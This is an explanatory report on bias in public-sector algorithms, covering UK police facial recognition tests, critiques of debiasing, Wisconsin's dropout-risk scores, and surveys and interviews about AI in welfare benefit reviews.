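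A difference between groups is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance when their true rates are equal. Significance depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the gap, so a small test can miss a large difference. NPL compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and calculated a 6.8% probability of differences at least this large arising by chance, above the usual limit of 5%. Comparing only Black women with Black men, as NPL did for the older algorithm, gives a probability of about 3% using its published margins. That comparison is less convincing because it picks out one of the widest gaps after seeing the results, but it shows that significance can depend on the choice of test.

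Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, partly because the test included only 60 Black women. If the algorithm were prone to mismatching 5% of Black women, a sample of 60 would include none of those women about one time in 20. The range of thresholds that gave perfect results also depends on the test's highest score for a wrong match and its lowest score for a correct one. A high-scoring wrong match would be more likely in a larger database, and poor photographs could lower the scores of correct matches, so the range might shrink or disappear in police use.

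Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that London's Metropolitan Police said a 2023 National Physical Laboratory test had found no significant bias in its live facial recognition, but that others disputed this analysis.

It is not publicly clear whether forces were routinely using the Idemia algorithm by late 2026. In February, Hanson said that operational testing would take place in the coming months. In March, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police were still using the old algorithm and whether they would have to keep the new one within the unbiased settings. In November, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial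 Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). This suggests that police were still using the old algorithm during at least part of the inspection, which was due to start by the end of March.

### How far training data explains the gap

Public attention to unequal errors in face software grew after *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They also found that two standard collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, so these error rates do not apply to police searches.

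The study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to begin assessing identification software for demographic differences, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST's 2019 report covered 189 algorithms. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) summarises NIST's results as showing that false positives can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. Many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but several from Chinese developers had low ones. This suggests that training data matter, since Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, although NIST did not test the cause.

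Unrepresentative training data could plausibly lead to more false positives for Black women. Training teaches the software to give high scores to two photographs of the same person and low scores to photographs of different people. If the training data include few Black women, the software has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, so photographs of two different Black women may score too highly. With a single threshold for everyone, more of these pairs are then wrongly reported as matches.

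The two NPL tests show that much of the older algorithm's gap between Black and white women's false positive rates came from the software. Both tests used the same volunteers and nearly the same balanced database, so neither photo quality nor the number of Black women in the database can by itself explain why one algorithm had a much larger gap. The older algorithm, set to 0.80, had an overall false positive rate of 2.7%, and its rate for Black women was almost 100 times its rate for white women. When the newer algorithm had a similar overall rate of 2%, its rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, a ratio of about 3.5.

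NPL tested only finished products, which differ in design as well as in training data, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the data. To do that, a developer would have to retrain one algorithm on different mixes of faces. Researchers have run similar experiments on algorithms that analyse skin lesions and detect fake videos. The older algorithm's false positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41, a gap that a shortage of photographs from one ethnic group would not explain.

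Large relative gaps persist even in much newer software. CaraComp cites the Federation of American Scientists for a March 2025 result that uses the regional and age groups of NIST's continuing tests. With the best-performing system, West African women over 65 had a false positive rate 358 times that of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups and does not measure absolute risk. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher would be about one in 2,800. But when police search millions of photographs, even a low false positive rate can produce wrong matches.

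An agency can choose better software without knowing what causes a gap. Biometric Update reports that in 2020 Cognitec released the version in the Police National Database, and that it has updated its software several times since. The Home Office could have compared newer versions and rival products years ago by running a test like NPL's.

### Whose photographs, whose searches and whose decision

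The Police National Database is roughly 100 times the size of NPL's test database. POST counts more than 16.5 million facial records in it, and Wilding and Boffey put the number of custody photographs above 19 million. If every photograph had the same independent chance of causing a false match, a database 100 times larger would raise a false match rate of 0.04% to about 4%, and a rate of 2.7% to about 94%. The real increase is probably smaller, since some faces attract far more false matches than others, and forces may use a different threshold. Still, police should not treat the laboratory percentages as the error rates of their own searches.

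A facial recognition search can wrongly match only people whose photographs are in the database, and some of those photographs should not be there. Computer Weekly reports that one official review put the number of illegally retained custody images at "hundreds of thousands", while a former biometrics commissioner estimated "several million". Black people would face a higher risk of false matches if police had arrested them more often and kept their photographs, even if the algorithm worked equally well for everyone.

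The results also depend on whom police search for. NPL recalculated its results for different mixes of searches, with a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 37% of the top wrong candidates when all six groups had equal weight, but 9% when the searches followed the pattern of recent arrests, of which Black women made up about 1%. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests but 27% of the top wrong candidates. NPL concluded that the mix of searches can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

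Officers' choices can create a disparity that no algorithm test would detect. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) describes officers photographing people with a phone and searching for a match. Ethnic minorities were 24% of the 271 people scanned in 2025, compared with 11% of people arrested and about 7% of the area's population. These numbers do not show whether officers had good reasons for each scan, but better software would not change whom they chose to photograph.

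Laboratory tests exclude the people who decide what to do with a match. Ministers stress that trained staff examine every candidate and need other evidence before acting. But the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that some acted without enough further inquiries. Users also uploaded blurred photographs and pictures with several faces. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database as of November 2025. The human rights committee has since raised allegations that facial recognition errors led to wrongful arrests of ethnic minority men, and asked the Home Secretary how many such cases there have been.

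## Interviews, surveys and the structural critique

Police chiefs could shrink the racial gap in facial recognition by raising a threshold, but that would not change whom officers photograph or what they do with a match. The structural critique applies similar reasoning to debiasing in general. Critics argue that a model can meet its fairness criterion and still be part of an unfair system. Debiasing leaves the agency's aim, label and choice of groups unchanged, along with the unequal conditions people live in and what happens to them after the model flags them.

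### What debiasing takes as given

Computer scientists usually describe a program by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this approach doesn't work for fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as the courts, not of the tools they use. They describe five traps that people can fall into when they overlook this.

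The "framing trap" is judging a model without considering the people who act on its recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends jailing 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants before trial. If judges follow 90% of the recommendations for Black defendants and 60% of those for white defendants, and jail nobody else, they will jail 18% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants, even though the tool flags both groups at the same rate.

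The "portability trap" is reusing a method where its assumptions don't hold. Reweighting, for example, suits a difference caused by uneven checking, but not a real difference. The "formalism trap" is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues point out that firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. A measure based only on outcomes can't distinguish these cases, because the person is fired in both.

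A tool may also change the institution that adopts it, which they call the "ripple effect trap". Judges sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation. A score for the risk of reoffending may lead them to put more weight on keeping people locked up, because the score helps with that aim. Finally, the "solutionism trap" is to assume that the best answer involves technology.

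In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), commissioned by the campaign group European Digital Rights, Balayn and Gürses argue that relying on debiasing lets the companies that supply AI systems decide what counts as discrimination and how much correction is enough. They want tests for bias to include an assessment of the system's purpose. Such an assessment could examine, for instance, why a benefit review model looks only for overpayments. They also want affected people to be able to trigger an independent audit, and they would keep debiasing for the narrow applications that suit it.

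Better measurement can answer part of the critique. Ferrara shows that equal flag rates can hide unequal treatment, since a model may penalise a group on one input and favour it on another. His test trains a second model to predict people's group from how much each input contributed to their scores. If its predictions are better than chance, he concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. This standard is demanding because, if one group has less in savings, savings will contribute differently to its members' scores even when the same rule applies to everyone.

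Ferrara uses "structural" more narrowly than the critics do, to describe systems in which people's outcomes depend on networks or rankings. One of his examples is a route planner that improves traffic across a city but takes passing trade away from shops in certain neighbourhoods. Checking each prediction on its own would not reveal that harm.

### The case for correcting models anyway

An agency that gives up a model usually goes back to human judgement, which may also be biased, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers. For its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision making*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation chose sectors that already had evidence of historic bias in their decisions. Selbst and colleagues accept that human judgement may be biased, and they don't reject models in principle. They recommend that designers assess a tool together with at least some of the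 people or rules around it. Human bias means that dropping a model won't necessarily make a service fair, but it doesn't justify any particular model. An agency should compare the model with its own staff on the same cases.

A second reply is that people can correct a disparity once they have measured it. The researchers who studied the health-cost model found a flawed label and helped the manufacturer replace it, so technical work can include questioning what an agency takes as given. It can also partly account for the consequences of errors. *Mitigating negative impacts from socio-technical AI* describes training models with a different weight for each kind of error, such as counting a false positive as twice as bad as a missed case. These models did better for disadvantaged groups than models with fairness constraints. Someone still has to choose the weights, though, and the people affected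 by the errors may disagree with the choice.

Refusing a tool can also hurt people. If Johnson County dropped its model and its crisis team chose people at random, the team would probably reach fewer of those about to return to jail, and the people it missed would never know they might have had help. This argument is strongest when the people flagged get help that works. It's weaker for fraud checks, where the benefit to people who avoid a check because of the model has to be weighed against the harm to those it wrongly flags.

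Researchers can test much of what is in dispute, including whether a model makes fewer mistakes than staff do, whether staff act on flags in the same way for every group, and whether a flag leads to a better outcome. Evidence alone can't determine whether a city should screen everyone who applies for welfare, or how many missed errors would justify one needless home visit. Whether something simpler would work as well as a model is also partly a factual question, and researchers in Wisconsin studied it.

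### Wisconsin's early-warning scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the students and their schools, and labelled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk. The department recommended that schools look at the high-risk students first. It wanted to reduce large inequalities in graduation rates. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students.

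In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later graduation outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, against 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The system was fairly good at ranking students by risk.

The scores were less reliable for ranking students of different races against each other. They were too low for everyone, especially White students. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached White students before non-White students with the same risk. The predictions were more accurate for non-White students, which put those students at a disadvantage.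 Perdomo and colleagues say that the department should have fixed this and that methods for doing so exist.

#### Whether a flag helped students graduate

Correcting the scores would benefit students only if a high-risk label helped them. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether it did with a natural experiment, comparing students just on either side of the cutoff between labels. These students had almost the same predicted risk, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label. The comparison included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

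Among 1,888 students near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have made no difference. If the effect is real, it is about as large as the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, so it doesn't show how the system affected those at greatest risk.

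According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools what to do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. As a result, no one can tell whether the extra help failed or whether many flagged students never got any.

A federal trial of early-warning systems also gives limited encouragement. It covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and about half the schools were randomly assigned to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence. Perdomo and colleagues say the trial found no other effects, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says it also found fewer failed courses. A one-year trial was too short to show much about graduation.

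Labeling students high risk may itself harm them. Kennise Perry, a former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance". Her comment does not show that labels lowered anyone's results, but it suggests a harm that a study of graduation rates could miss.

#### Whether individual predictions added anything

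Perdomo and colleagues then built two new models. One used everything known about each student, and the other used only facts about the student's school and district, such as class size and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% with the lowest predicted chance of graduating.

| | Individual and school data | School and district data only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
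| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |

The individual data improved the prediction from 61% to 68%, so in a group of 4,400 students the full model found about 300 more who would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this improvement hardly matters for policy. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces 220 more graduates whichever list a school uses.

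That conclusion depends on how the help works. If tutoring instead worked for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, it would produce about 215 extra on-time graduates from the first list and 176 from the second, so individual predictions would be worth having. Wisconsin's records can't be used to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

Targeting whole schools also misses students who struggle at successful ones. The full model gave about 10% of the test students less than a 90% chance of graduating but they were outside the school-based high-risk group. However, targeting schools allows different remedies, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over two-thirds of the students at those five were Black or Hispanic. Bringing those schools closer to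 the state average might do more for equality than adjusting anyone's score. Perdomo and colleagues attribute the strength of school-level prediction to Wisconsin's segregation, and warn against assuming that it would work as well in places like New York City.

#### Why a fair prediction may do no good

A hypothetical college has two groups of students, each with 100 who are struggling. Its model flags 60 of them in each group, so recall is equal at 60%. Advisers have time to contact half of the flagged students, and one in ten of those contacted finishes as a result, which is three students per group. Raising recall to 70% would increase this to 3.5, while hiring enough advisers to contact every flagged student would increase it to six.

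*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Expanding an agency's capacity to screen people usually does more good than improving its predictions, except when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

Two groups can also receive unequal help when the model performs equally well for both. If the college's advisers contacted 50 of the flagged students in one group and 10 in the other, five students would finish in the first group and one in the second, even though the model's recall would still be 60% in both.

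### What people who build models say about fairness

A fairness method helps only if people in an agency have the time and authority to use it. For *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector*, Beresford (2023) interviewed data practitioners at DWP and held workshops on the department's culture. She also interviewed team members and ethics experts about AuroraAI, a Finnish government project to recommend services to citizens.

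Beresford found that practitioners were often under pressure to deliver results quickly, which left little time to think about the social side of bias. That pressure could encourage what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", since improving a reported metric takes less time than improving a service. The practitioners also worked within policies that others had decided. This supports the critics' claim that debiasing leaves a system's aim unquestioned, though it suggests that the staff doing it may have little choice.

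For *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) interviewed four experts and used the answers to design a survey of researchers in the Netherlands who use machine learning in public health. Of the 73 who completed it, 72% reported taking little or no action to reduce bias, and 81% reported little or no monitoring of fairness. Only 14% used formal fairness measures, although 67% used sensitivity analyses to look for bias.

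Of the researchers who responded, 84% would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for greater fairness, but about half said that their organisation offered no training on fairness. Most had barely tried debiasing, although critics worry that institutions rely on it too heavily.

The respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how common the practices are elsewhere. People may also exaggerate their good habits in surveys. Some of the inaction may have been reasonable, since 22% said they had observed no bias, although researchers who never measure bias are unlikely to find it.

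### What claimants say about AI and benefit reviews

Beresford also found that public-sector teams had little evidence of what the public thought and had to imagine it. A survey by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, suggests that these teams could easily guess wrong. The researchers asked people in the US and UK whether they would accept faster AI decisions on benefits if more eligible applicants were wrongly rejected.

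They first surveyed 987 Americans, a fifth of whom received welfare, and then 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom received Universal Credit. Some participants answered for themselves, and others guessed how the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would answer. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants' own answers averaged about 6 points lower than non-claimants' in both countries.

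Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though UK participants could earn a bonus for accurate guesses. UK claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not clearly improve non-claimants' guesses. Telling people that they could appeal to a human had no clear effect on their preferences, so agencies should not assume that an appeal process will persuade claimants to accept AI.

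In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but the two groups gave fairly similar weight to wrongful rejections. Claimants' reluctance may therefore have more to do with seeing less value in a quick decision than with a greater fear of mistakes.

These differences are modest, and the choices were hypothetical. In every scenario the AI was at best as accurate as officials, so the results don't show how claimants would feel about a system that made fewer mistakes than officials do. Dong and colleagues also did not ask about errors that fall more heavily on some groups. Their surveys measure what people will accept, not whether a system is biased, and a majority could approve of a system that treats a minority badly.

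Interviews can show in more detail what a check is like for the person going through it. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 Universal Credit claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review. They concluded that there are significant questions about whether DWP can keep the process fair as the scheme expands.

Universal Credit claimants under review have to send identity documents and bank statements and attend a telephone appointment. NCC Housing's *Universal Credit claimant review* warns that their payments will stop if they don't. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so the other four in five claimants had to meet these demands even though their claims were correct.

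DWP picked the first claims for review at random in 2022 and then began using risk rules, according to its *TCR Update* (2022). The model it is now testing would change who gets a review, but not what a review involves. Even if the model's error rates were equal across groups, a person it wrongly selected would still have to send in their bank statements and could lose their income by missing a call.

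Twenty-two interviews can't show how common a problem is. If one in ten reviewed claimants had a certain bad experience, a random group of 22 would include nobody who had it about 10% of the time. For an experience that affected one in 50, the chance would be 64%. People who agree to an interview are also not a random group, and those with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

A larger survey can estimate how widespread an experience is. The Administrative Fairness Lab's *Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* combined a survey of 1,514 claimants with 50 interviews with claimants, advisers and officials to identify what makes a process feel just. But claimants know how DWP treated them, not whether it would have selected a similar person from another group for review. To find out, researchers would need DWP's figures, by group, on how many people with correct claims it reviewed and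 how many it did not.
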